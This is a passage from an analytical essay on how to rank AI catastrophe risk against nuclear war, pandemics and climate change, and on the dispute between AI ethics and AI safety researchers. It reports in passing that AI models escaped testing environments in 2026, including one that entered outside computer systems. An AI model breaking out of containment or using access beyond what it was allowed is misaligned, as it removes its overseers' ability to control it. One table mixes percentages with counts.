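The ranking of the dangers depends as much on the date as on the outcome. Both groups thought a nuclear catastrophe was more likely than an AI catastrophe by 2030, and the superforecasters thought it was fifty times more likely. In 2022, either group's forecasts therefore supported the claim that nuclear war is the nearer danger. The experts' forecasts also supported the claim that AI is the greater danger this century, for both catastrophe and extinction, while the superforecasters' forecasts supported it only for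 extinction.

The organizers asked about pathogens separately, partly because their funders worried that discussing them openly could give people dangerous ideas. Superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 0.8 percent for engineered pathogens and 1 percent for natural ones, which together come to a little less than their figure for AI. Their combined figure for extinction from pathogens was 0.012 percent, far below their figures for AI and nuclear war. The experts thought engineered pathogens were far more dangerous and put the chance that one would cause extinction at 1 percent, higher than their figure for nuclear war. But Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that the experts' median for a catastrophe from natural pathogens was 0.85 percent, slightly below the superforecasters'.

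The superforecasters agreed with Ord that AI was the most likely cause of extinction. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, says they also agreed about the ratios between dangers, but the ratios differ. Ord's figure for AI is a hundred times his figure for nuclear war, while the superforecasters' figure for AI is about five times theirs. Ord also ranked engineered pandemics far above nuclear war, and the superforecasters ranked them below it.

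The tournament did not produce a comparable estimate for climate change, so its results cannot support or refute the claim that climate change is a greater danger than AI.

### How far to trust the forecasts

Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to this subject because feedback about accuracy comes slowly. A superforecaster's record over two years may be weak evidence of how accurate their forecasts for 2100 are.

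Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither experts nor superforecasters changed the other group's views much in four months of discussion, even though they could earn money by persuading people.

The experts were not a random sample of their professions. About 42 percent of them, and 9 percent of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which many people consider AI risk a priority. A participant in the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* noted that 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually worried.

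Superforecasters have a better record, and the participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of AI risk. Among the top fifth of superforecasters by that measure, the median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088 percent. But superforecasters are a small community who often discuss forecasts with each other. The top fifth's advantage came from predicting other superforecasters' answers, which doesn't test whether they are right about AI.

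Estimates of very small probabilities can also depend on the answer format. In a parallel survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as one in a million, gave extinction estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute thought the effect would be weaker among experts and superforecasters, who are more used to probabilities, but nobody had tested how much weaker.

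These problems affect the size of the estimates more than their order. Participants who gave high numbers for AI also tended to give high numbers for pathogens and nuclear war, which suggests that some people are more pessimistic than others. Two people could disagree tenfold about every danger and still rank the dangers the same way. The superforecasters judged nuclear war more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but AI more likely to kill everyone. That ranking is therefore more useful than any single percentage.

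### What the pace of AI progress does to the estimates

The tournament ended on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. AI has since advanced faster than most forecasters expected. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compared 18 months of progress with different groups' predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

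Todd's own forecast was too cautious. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. By September 2026 it had reached 94 percent. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent didn't expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026.

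Some groups did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined median forecasts for the end of 2025 and found most of them fairly close. The forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7 percent. But forecasters underestimated progress on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, by 20 percentage points. This error matters because hacking is one of the abilities that could make an AI hard to contain.

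Some of the tournament's low estimates depended on doubt that advanced AI would arrive in time. Teams argued that current methods might stop working without new breakthroughs and that earlier predictions of advanced AI had a poor record. Those arguments look weaker now, so forecasters who relied on them should raise their estimates. The ranking could easily change, because the superforecasters' 4 percent for nuclear war is slightly less than twice their figure for an AI catastrophe.

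It is harder to say how much the superforecasters would raise their estimate. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, which it defined roughly as AI that can cheaply replace human labor, would exist by 2070. The superforecasters then gave a median estimate of 1 percent for extinction by 2100. The same people had earlier given a median of 0.225 percent for extinction caused by AI, so Hadshar concluded that their estimate had more than quadrupled. But the later question did not specify the cause of extinction, and the superforecasters' median for extinction from all causes was already 1 percent in the tournament. The real increase may therefore be much smaller.

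Faster progress, such as a high score in mathematics, also doesn't address the other reasons given by forecasters who doubted that AI would cause a catastrophe. They said that killing billions of people would be a huge logistical challenge, that people would defend themselves, and that AI could improve security as well as damage it. Todd notes that forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment and economic output by now, so powerful AI can exist for some time before it changes much. Company leaders have the best record of predicting capabilities, but that doesn't make Hubinger's or anyone else's estimate of the risk of extinction correct.

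AI may eventually help with the forecasts. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), the writer Scott Alexander reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. It is still unknown how well they do on unusual questions, and the chance of extinction by 2100 is a very unusual one.

### How the ranking depends on the measure

Pandemics have killed far more people so far than climate change, nuclear weapons or AI. Estimates of deaths from the 1918 influenza alone range from 17 million to 100 million. Climate change ranks a distant second, followed by nuclear weapons and then AI. Ranking dangers by past deaths favors older ones, and in 1944 the count for nuclear weapons would have been zero.

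AI and nuclear war are much closer when compared by expected deaths this century. With a population of eight billion, a catastrophe as the tournament defines it means at least 800 million deaths. On the superforecasters' medians, AI has a 0.38 percent chance of killing everyone, which is about 30 million expected deaths, and a further 1.75 percent chance of killing at least 800 million people but not everyone, which adds at least 14 million. The total is at least 44 million. The same calculation for nuclear war gives 6 million plus 31 million, or at least 37 million.

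AI's narrow lead in expected deaths depends on how many people a catastrophe short of extinction would kill. If the average were above about 1.1 billion, whichever danger caused the catastrophe, nuclear war would rank first. The nuclear famine models that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites project 2 billion and 5 billion deaths, so anyone who trusts them has a good case for ranking nuclear war first.

The calculation understates the danger of pandemics and climate change because it ignores everything that kills less than a tenth of humanity. It would not count a repeat of the 1918 influenza or slow damage from warming. The one cause of death that Prideaux cited now kills about 97,000 people a year. At that rate it would kill roughly 7 million people by 2100, and further warming would probably raise the rate.

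Both groups of forecasters gave AI the highest chance of causing human extinction, by 2050 and by 2100. For 2100, both put that chance at about five times the chance from nuclear war. Climate change and natural pandemics rank very low on this measure because researchers struggle to describe how either could kill everyone on its own.

Reversibility is the hardest measure to apply. Willis and colleagues have high confidence that extinction would be permanent, but medium confidence in what they know about recovery from a catastrophe, for which history offers some examples. They have low confidence about whether humanity would recover from a collapse of civilization. Their report lists ways to improve recovery from nuclear war, such as stockpiling food, and from pandemics, such as developing medicines faster. For AI, it lists "not applicable" because nobody knows what kind of catastrophe people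 would be recovering from.

People could also permanently lose control to AI without mass death. The tournament's definitions would count this as neither a catastrophe nor an extinction, so if it is at all likely, the forecasts understate the danger from AI.

Willis and colleagues chose not to rank the six dangers they studied by probability, even though Congress had ordered the assessment. They thought the evidence was too thin for some dangers, and varied too much in kind between them, for a single number to be informative. Instead, they described four kinds of harm: deaths, damage to ecosystems, damage to economies and governments, and the loss of basic human capabilities such as health or control over one's surroundings. A disaster that killed relatively few people could still be catastrophic if governments stopped functioning. They avoided claiming more than anyone knows, but their approach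 gives little help to someone deciding which of two dangers to prioritize.

### Why the dangers are not independent

AI, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics overlap a good deal, though every ranking so far has treated them as separate. The most significant consequence of AI that Willis and colleagues list is that it amplifies other catastrophic risks, including these three.

*Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports a survey of American national security professionals that covers several of these connections. The institute conducted the survey with the Forecasting Research Institute and with support from the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2023 call for a pause. Participants included former senior officials and retired generals and admirals. Forty percent of participants saw at least a 5 percent chance that AI would cause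 a catastrophe killing at least 10 million people by 2050.

The result is less alarming than it sounds, because it implies that the median answer was below 5 percent. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 5 percent chance to a disaster about eighty times as deadly over the same period. But the survey closed before the incidents of summer 2026, and its lead author expects they would have changed the answers.

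On nuclear weapons, 76 percent of the 42 specialists who answered thought AI would affect deterrence or strategic stability. Their leading worries were that AI would give commanders wrong or ambiguous advice and that people under time pressure would trust it too readily. Both problems could occur even if the AI had no goals of its own. The near misses of the Cold War ended well partly because people doubted their instruments, and an officer with four minutes to decide may be less inclined to doubt a system that is usually right.

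In the main survey, 96 percent said that humans should make any decision to use nuclear weapons, but that rule would not prevent this kind of mistake. In 2025, RAND researchers described six ways that AI could lead to a major war, but they thought AI probably wouldn't lead to one.

Pathogens are a more immediate concern. Of the 25 specialists in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons who answered the survey's questions on this subject, 52 percent thought AI was more helpful to attackers, and 12 percent thought it favored defenders. Seventy percent expected AI to meaningfully increase the risk of bioweapons development within three years.

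For a 2025 study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity to estimate the annual risk of an epidemic caused by people, whether accidentally or deliberately. Their median estimate was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if language models acquired certain capabilities. Over ten years, the risk would be 3 percent in the first case and 14 percent in the second. An epidemic is a far smaller event than the death of a tenth of humanity, but a fivefold increase in its risk would matter even to someone who thinks AI takeover is nonsense.

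Of the 42 specialists who answered on cybersecurity, 88 percent expected AI to bring significant or transformational gains for defenders, but 57 percent expected the balance to shift toward attackers in the near term. A cyberattack on a power grid or a hospital system would also make any other disaster harder to manage.

AI could worsen climate change or help to limit it. Data centers use a lot of electricity, and those that run on gas or coal add to emissions, but AI may also help researchers design better batteries or cheaper solar cells. Willis and colleagues suggest judging AI by its net risk, the danger left after subtracting the technology's benefits and the effect of any precautions. Some other dangers, such as asteroids, have no benefits to subtract. If AI produced a vaccine quickly enough to stop one severe pandemic, it might prevent more deaths than many of its present harms cause,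 though the same knowledge of viruses could also help someone build a virus.

These connections make it hard to say which danger a disaster belongs to. If a terrorist used a language model to design a virus, one person could attribute the deaths to a pandemic and another to AI. A critic who says that pandemics matter more than AI may be worried about the same event as a researcher who fears AI mainly because of engineered viruses.

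Damage from one danger can also leave people less able to deal with another. ÓhÉigeartaigh expects that a nuclear war, even if it fell far short of killing everyone, would severely weaken the world's ability to respond to other threats. Some precautions help regardless of how a disaster starts. Vermeer recommends fewer nuclear weapons, tighter control of the strongest greenhouse gases and better surveillance for new diseases, which would leave a hostile AI or government with fewer ways to kill people.

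## What is the case for putting AI's present harms first?

Critics who put AI's present harms first argue that researchers have documented those harms, the victims are identifiable, and governments know several ways to help them. They also suspect that AI companies gain from talk of distant catastrophe and that a narrow group has decided what everyone else discusses.

### Known victims and known remedies

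Alex Hanna, director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and Emily Bender argued for putting present harms first in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, published in Scientific American in early 2024. The harms they list include wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography. Much of the rest concerns work. Software that manages employees helps companies cheat them of wages. Badly paid contractors label traumatic material so that chatbots can learn not to produce it. Some employers lay people off, then rehire them at lower pay to correct AI output.

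Wrongful arrests have identifiable victims and leave court records. If a city changes its rules, researchers can count wrongful arrests the following year and see whether the change helped. Nobody can test efforts to prevent extinction this way, so a person who thinks extinction is the greater danger could still believe that the next dollar is safer spent on present harms.

Critics have also proposed remedies. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper by Bender, Timnit Gebru and others about the risks of large language models. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* objected to the letter. It attributed harms to the people and corporations who deploy automated systems, and asked regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor practices. Data & Society's *AI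 Harms Are Already Here* (2023) called for laws that protect people's rights instead of industry self-regulation.

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, describe such work at AlgorithmWatch, a European advocacy group. The group develops methods for assessing how an AI system affects people's fundamental rights. It also tested chatbots before regional elections in Germany and found that safeguards against election misinformation often failed to recognize regional candidates. A company can fix this kind of fault once somebody finds it.

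Some remedies are less simple. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), one of the main disputes between the two fields is whether the recommendations of AI ethics can be put into practice. A law that requires "accountability", for example, still has to specify who must answer for what.

Gebru, who founded DAIR, blames many present harms on the ambition to build one system that does everything. Her example (Gebru 2026, in *Frugal AI*) is Whisper, an OpenAI model that transcribes and translates speech. Doctors have used it for patient notes, and it sometimes invents whole passages. It turned one remark about a man wearing a necklace into a statement that he had a knife and had killed several people. Nobody can check the transcript unless the recording is kept. Older speech recognition made mistakes, but Gebru says it did not invent text this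 way. She argues that a system without a defined task is "never going to be safe" because engineers cannot say what its output should be.

She also describes a distraction that costs people money. After Meta announced a model that could translate 200 languages, 55 of them African, potential investors told small African language companies to close because Facebook had solved the problem. She says OpenAI staff warned such companies that its models would soon put them out of business. This is good evidence that grand promises can deprive useful work of funding. But investors left because they believed in powerful AI, not because they feared extinction, so the example supports a complaint about the race to build such systems more than one about people who warn against it.

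Hanna and Bender weaken their case when they compare chatbots to Magic 8 Balls and deny that chatbots can reason. That description no longer fits systems that have solved a Millennium Prize problem. Most of the harms they list don't depend on the description, since an employer can use a brilliant system to underpay people, but their dismissal of extinction risk does, at least in part. They had not softened their position by May 2026, when they devoted a podcast episode, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (Bender and Hanna, 2026), to criticizing a panel on existential risk that Senator Sanders had hosted.

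### Who bears the harm, and who leads the debate

Margaret Mitchell, another author of the Stochastic Parrots paper, used to oversee ethical AI research at Google. (She is not Melanie Mitchell, who calls the extinction claim speculative.) Margaret Mitchell told Reuters that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

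Nancy Jecker, a bioethicist who led a 2024 paper on the subject in the Journal of Medical Ethics, says in the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* that most people in the technology industry are privileged in not having to fear that a biased algorithm will deny them a job, a bank loan or parole. She wants people to weigh AI's existential risk along with the damage it does today, as she says they do with nuclear weapons and climate change.

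*Mind the Gap!* uses the term "deferred justice" for what happens when the balance between present and future harms is wrong and fair treatment has to wait until a speculative danger has been dealt with. Comparisons of expected deaths don't count this unfairness. A woman rejected by a faulty hiring program has a claim against the company that sold it, even if the company is also working to prevent extinction. Fairness is a good reason not to postpone her remedy, but since an AI catastrophe would kill her too, it doesn't justify neglecting that risk.

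The complaint about a narrow group has some documentary support. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* describes how Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, came to make AI safety a priority. Its investigation consisted of informal talks with researchers and investors who had already raised the alarm. Karnofsky said this was because no academic field had the relevant expertise. He wrote that he knew of nobody who had clearly thought more about the issues than Nick Bostrom and the staff of MIRI, a small research institute in Berkeley. There may have been few others to ask, but a funder who talks mainly to people worried about a risk will not learn much about why others disagree with them.

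Loi and colleagues also examine the money's role in politics. In 2022 an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed Max Katz in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. Most advocates for people harmed by hiring software have no comparable access. Loi and colleagues call Katz's access direct influence, but they do not name anything that Heinrich did differently because of it.

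Jecker cites a Stanford analysis of papers on AI ethics, which found that authors from the technology industry published 71 percent more than academics between 2014 and 2022. That figure doesn't show how many of the papers concerned extinction. Her example of a better approach, a university partnership in which Amazon and Nvidia invest, also seems open to her own worry about conflicts of interest.

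Gebru and Émile Torres make a harsher charge in a paper that DAIR summarizes. They trace the goal of building human-level AI to the twentieth-century eugenics movement and say people pursuing it use the language of "safety" to evade accountability. An idea's origins may explain some of its followers' blind spots, but they cannot show that the danger is unreal. The support for a slowdown in the survey that Sandle reported also suggests that concern about AI extends well beyond the people Karnofsky consulted.

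### What companies might gain

According to Swoboda and colleagues, the June 2023 editorial in *Nature* argued that talk of an all-powerful machine feeds a race between nations, which encourages investment, weakens the case for regulation and makes a war fought with AI weapons more likely. It also argued that this talk lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate discussion of the risks, so that other people's views go unheard. In a passage that Price quotes, the editorial compared the warnings to a magician's sleight of hand.

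Hanna and Bender later developed the idea in a book. According to the journalist John Horgan's summary in *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School*, they regard talk of doom as a clever type of hype, because a machine that could kill everyone must be extraordinarily powerful, and the public then has to trust the companies that make it. Horgan himself compares AI executives to mobsters running a protection racket.

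Loi and colleagues add that an executive who wants to look responsible at low cost has a reason to focus on extinction rather than present harms. If AI stays controllable, the company loses nothing by having worried about extinction, and if control is lost, profits no longer matter. Rules on bias, copyright or working conditions, however, would cost money this year.

That reasoning was more convincing when the warnings led only to research grants. In September 2026 the heads of several companies called for a slowdown that could cost their companies a great deal if governments imposed it. A critic can reply that established companies survive slowdowns better than newcomers, and that nobody has imposed one yet.

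The Montreal AI Ethics Institute suspects that even withholding a product can be a form of marketing. In April 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Mythos Preview was too capable for general release. The institute compared such announcements to "fear, uncertainty and doubt", a phrase that Gene Amdahl, a former IBM engineer, coined in the 1970s for an aggressive sales tactic. The comparison is inexact, because Amdahl was complaining that IBM's salespeople made customers afraid of other companies' computers, whereas Anthropic was describing dangers in its own model. Withholding a model can make it more desirable, but the company also gives up sales.

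Lazar and colleagues questioned the sincerity of the 2023 statement on different grounds. They argued that if the executives who signed it believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should have shut down their data centers and handed everything over to governments. An executive could answer, conveniently but perhaps correctly, that the danger lies some years away or that less careful rivals would carry on.

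In such cases, Price advises disregarding attacks on the motives of whoever raises an alarm, unless those motives bear on the person's credibility. A financial interest does bear on credibility, but a motive is not evidence that anyone has been distracted.

### The distraction argument, premise by premise

Swoboda and colleagues, whose paper appeared in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology* in March 2026, give the distraction argument in this form:

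1. Talk of existential risk has four effects: more hype and investment, policy discussions dominated by executives who favor self-regulation, public debate about future risks, and laws for future systems.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore, it distracts from those harms.

The argument is valid, but it requires the critics to establish all four effects, when one would be enough if it drew away enough attention.

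Swoboda and colleagues accept that investment in AI has risen sharply. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion. They see no evidence that fear of extinction caused this and think that ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear. They add that investment could also pay for work on present harms. ChatGPT is surely the main cause, but fear could still have contributed. The paper barely discusses *Nature*'s claim about a race between nations, in which frightening descriptions of AI might persuade a government that it must not come second.

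They deny that concern about existential risk explains why executives are prominent in AI policy. Academics, politicians and philanthropists also signed the 2023 statement, and executives have long dominated policy in other industries, usually by playing down risks, as tobacco companies did. But the signatures don't show who gets meetings with ministers. Visitor logs and lists of witnesses at hearings would be better evidence. The tobacco comparison is also weak evidence, since a company could exaggerate a distant danger while playing down the harm its product does now.

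The evidence on how companies frame the debate is the thinnest. Swoboda and colleagues cite Google's chief executive, who in February 2024 called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from the company's image generator "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. But any company responds to a public embarrassment, and one response is little evidence of what its lobbyists discuss. Swoboda and colleagues also cite a complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers that the company's agreements stopped employees from reporting safety risks to regulators, and take it as a sign that OpenAI wanted less talk of every kind of harm. But OpenAI could equally have wanted to choose which harms people talked about.

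The evidence on legislation is better. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. Politicians had plainly not forgotten present harms. But California's legislature had already spent months on the bill that Newsom vetoed, and one state and one order are a small sample.

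Swoboda and colleagues reply to the second premise that attention is not always zero-sum and that interest in existential risk may even increase interest in other AI risks. They rely heavily on a 2023 analysis by one writer, Grunewald, who looked at measures such as Google searches for AI ethics and funding for organizations in the field. Even if interest held steady or rose, talk of extinction could still have drawn some attention away, because interest might have risen faster without it.

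It concludes that the distraction argument is "largely unsupported". That fairly describes the case critics had made by then, but it doesn't prove that no distraction occurred. Another reason for caution is that Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute. Survey experiments test the distraction argument more directly, though only for individual opinions.

The verdict also doesn't affect most of the case for present harms. Even if talk of extinction has never distracted anyone, a hiring program may still be rejecting qualified people, and an extra inspector may still be the best use of the next $100,000.

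### Do critics apply the claim selectively?

Some people who worry about extinction doubt that the distraction claim is really about attention. Nobody complains that campaigns against drunk driving distract from speeding, though both compete for police time and news coverage. Most people expect concern about one to increase concern about the other. Critics of AI doom also don't usually complain that stories about copyright distract from stories about bias. If they object to only one competing topic, the objection may come from rivalry between two groups. Acting on the extinction warnings would raise the standing of the people who gave them and embarrass those who dismissed them.

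One possible answer from a critic is that the analogy assumes both dangers are real. Strangers have almost never poisoned Halloween candy, so a food inspector who has to keep answering questions about it could reasonably call it a distraction from salmonella. The complaint makes sense for a critic who thinks AI takeover is about as unlikely, but it then depends entirely on that estimate, which the critic has to defend.

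Some critics are also less selective than the objection implies. Jecker complains that talk of catastrophe hides AI's benefits for medicine as well as its harms. Hanna and Bender treat promises that AI will cure cancer or fix the climate as hype, just as they do warnings of catastrophe.

A critic can also point out that a reporter who covers AI has limited time, so a story on extinction may replace one on wage theft. But editors can assign more reporters during a big story.

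The point about standing may be less damaging than it looks. People who gain authority get invited to write rules, and a panel of extinction specialists may write different rules from a panel of employment lawyers. A critic who fears losing that influence has a real concern. But the concern is about who sits on the panel, so adding employment lawyers would address it without anyone having to stop discussing extinction.

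### Attempts to join the two concerns

To support working on short-term and long-term risks together, Price quotes a 2019 article by Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, who point out that people's later choices about technology may be "heavily constrained by decisions made now". For example, if hospitals buy systems that nobody can inspect, replacing them once they become more powerful will be expensive. Price also worries that limited time and money will be wasted if specialists divide the subject between them, and notes that Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher made similar points in 2023. That same year, in their Time magazine article *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan argued that addressing AI's current problems could help prevent extinction.

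The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh offers the most developed account of how that could be true. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. In a decisive catastrophe, an abrupt event such as a takeover by a superintelligence kills everyone or ruins humanity's prospects. In an accumulative one, smaller disruptions weaken society over many years until an event triggers an irreversible collapse.

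The harms that build up are familiar. False information damages trust in elections and the press, surveillance damages trust in governments, automation displaces workers, and cyberattacks expose weak infrastructure. Each makes the others harder to repair. For example, a country whose citizens no longer believe official warnings will cope worse with an attack on its power grid, and the damage can spread because banks, hospitals and food suppliers depend on one another. Eventually, a shock that a healthy society would have absorbed could be catastrophic.

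Loi and colleagues describe a similar chain, in which human rights violations erode democracy and governments lose the ability to cooperate against existential threats. They call it about as plausible a route to collapse as misaligned AI.

If either account is right, Hinton was wrong to set Gebru's concerns apart from his own as not "existentially serious", as he did in a 2023 interview that Kasirzadeh cites. But neither account shows how likely the outcome is. Kasirzadeh mentions critical thresholds without estimating them, and societies have recovered from wars and depressions that damaged trust and infrastructure far more than AI has so far. Present harms would also not all matter equally on this view. A defective hiring program is unjust, but it may do nothing to bring about a collapse, so someone who protects its victims only to prevent extinction has a weak reason to continue.

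Loi and colleagues accept that work on present harms and work on extinction risk could inform each other, but they doubt that the two concerns can be joined on equal terms. They argue that anyone who multiplies a small chance of extinction by countless future generations will always find that extinction risk outweighs present harms, so that "one framework is designed to override the other".

The problem is wider than they suggest, because even a small chance of losing everyone alive today can outweigh most present harms. Loi and colleagues' appeal to rights is a better answer. A court cannot deny someone a fair hearing because the money would save more lives elsewhere. Such rights set a minimum that governments owe each person, but they don't determine how to spend the money that is left, so funders still have to compare dangers when they allocate it.

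Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety mostly ignore each other's work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers, about half from the two main AI ethics conferences and half from AI safety. GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, scored each available paper on how directly it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the concerns of both.

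| How the paper treats the other field | Papers |
|---|---|
| Does not engage with it | 95.4 percent |
| Acknowledges it but pursues a separate agenda | 72 |
| Looks for common problems while admitting disagreements | 59 |
| Tries to discredit it | 32 |

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to address the dispute, but their scoring cannot show whether an omission was deliberate. A paper about a narrow statistical problem would count as disengaged because it didn't mention the other field. The low number of hostile papers is more informative, since it suggests that the quarrel takes place mostly in columns, interviews and social media. Ethics papers were more likely to be hostile, and safety papers were more likely to look for problems the two fields share.

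The two fields do share problems, including a lack of transparency, results that nobody can reproduce and weak governance. *Mind the Gap!* pairs some of the similar work that they do under different names. Ethics researchers who ask for transparency and safety researchers who study interpretability both want to know how a model reaches its answers. Ethicists' calls for accountability and safety researchers' work on "scalable oversight" both aim to let people supervise systems too complex to check line by line.

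Some critics have supported addressing present harms and future hazards together. In 2023 Alondra Nelson, a former adviser to President Biden, shared a statement against AI harms that Gebru had also signed. According to VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*, Nelson cited a working group's view that both present harms and uncertain future hazards "warrant urgent attention".

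### Where the priorities conflict

Even where present harms and catastrophic risks have problems in common, lawmakers still face some choices between them, because a law aimed at one can miss the other. When Newsom vetoed the 2024 bill on catastrophic risk, one of his objections was that it covered only the largest models, although smaller, more specialized ones could be just as disruptive. A program that ranks job applications may be far too small for such a law to cover, even if it rejects every applicant over 50. A hiring law would cover that program, but not a giant model that a company is still testing and no employer uses. The OpenAI model that got into outside computer systems in the summer of 2026 was being tested at the time.

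A legislature can pass both laws, but the agency that enforces them may have only one vacancy and have to choose between a statistician who can detect discrimination and a security engineer who can tell whether a model might escape.

Research funders face similar choices. Loi and colleagues put Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety research at $336 million by 2025. They complain that so much alignment money goes to existential risk that nearer problems, such as chatbots that manipulate people's emotions, can be neglected. Gebru's institute is building its own small computing cluster for a one-time cost of $400,000, because renting the same capacity would cost almost $2 million a year. The $336 million would have bought 840 such clusters, a number small language companies could hardly have used, but one or two percent of the money might have changed their prospects.

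Legislators' time is even scarcer. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* recommended in 2025 that policymakers and researchers, given their limited resources, spend most of their time and energy on risks more urgent than extinction, while making sure they understand the existential threat. This moderate position would allow a committee to spend four days on fraud and one on loss of control. Brookings offered it only "for the time being", so the escapes of 2026 are a reason to reconsider how that time is divided.

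Openness may be the hardest conflict to resolve, because the same act can reduce one danger and increase another. Hanna and Bender complained in Scientific American that nobody could test OpenAI's claims about GPT-4 while the company kept its training data secret. Gebru wants small organizations to share data and tools so that they can stop depending on large companies. But if a model can help design a pathogen, a company that publishes the whole model gives that help to everyone and cannot take it back. Regulators could require companies to let approved researchers inspect such a model privately. That would address much of Hanna and Bender's complaint, but it would not help small organizations that want to build on the model.

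### Policies that serve both

A duty to report incidents could help with both kinds of danger if lawmakers define an incident broadly enough. Companies would need to report more than disasters, or regulators would never hear about a transcription program that invents violence in a patient's notes. They would also need to report events that injured no customers, such as a model breaking out of a test. A law that covered both would give critics records they now have to get from journalists and lawsuits, and give safety researchers a count of near misses. Hospitals would also have to keep enough evidence for someone to investigate, such as the original recordings.

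Outside auditors need a legal right of access to the system. The same right would let one auditor submit identical job applications under men's and women's names to see whether the model favors men, and let an expert in another field test whether it gives dangerous help with a virus. Neither test is much use if the company chooses the auditors, pays them and can keep the results secret.

Protection for whistleblowers requires even less agreement about which danger is greater. The OpenAI employees who complained about restrictive agreements in 2024 were concerned about safety. But an agreement that stops an engineer from reporting a skipped safety test can also stop a colleague from reporting that a product discriminates, so a law that makes such agreements unenforceable would protect both.

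## Does worry about one danger reduce worry about another?

Pinker's claim that humanity has a finite budget of anxiety resembles a hypothesis in psychology called the finite pool of worry, which holds that people have a limited capacity for concern, so when they worry more about one threat, they worry less about others. The psychologist Elke Weber proposed it in 1997 to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls, according to *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021). Other researchers later applied it to climate change. If the hypothesis is right, a week of headlines about AI wiping out humanity should leave readers less worried about deepfakes, and a campaign about nuclear war should leave them less worried about AI.

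A rival hypothesis, affect generalization, predicts the opposite: a frightening event puts people in a state of mind that makes other dangers look worse too. In one set of experiments, people who read a short newspaper report of a tragic event gave higher estimates of how common many different misfortunes were. An account of a fatal stabbing raised estimates of homicide no more than it raised estimates of unrelated risks such as natural hazards, and a happy story lowered estimates for all the risks. If the same thing happens with AI, reading about an AI catastrophe should make people worry more about deepfakes and also about unrelated dangers such as floods.

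Worry about one danger could both reduce and increase worry about another. If the two effects were equally strong, they would cancel out, so a study in which worry stays the same doesn't show that both are absent.

### Headlines about AI catastrophe

Hoes and Gilardi ran the most direct test for AI in three online experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice. Before each experiment they registered their hypotheses, 69 in total, which makes it harder to pick out favorable results afterward.

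Some participants saw five headlines with their opening lines, and a control group saw none. One group read only about existential risks from AI, another only about its immediate risks, and a third only about its benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that style would not differ between the groups.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In February they rated AI's capability, meaning how likely they thought AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realized that this question might mix up two things, so in May they asked separately about likelihood (how probable the outcome was within ten years) and impact (how significant it would be if it happened). In June they asked about capability, likelihood and impact.

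The table shows how much the existential headlines changed people's ratings. The p-value in parentheses, adjusted for the number of hypotheses, is roughly the probability of an effect at least that large if the headlines made no difference. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant.

| What participants rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1 to 5) | +0.28 (below 0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
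| The same (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks (1 to 5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
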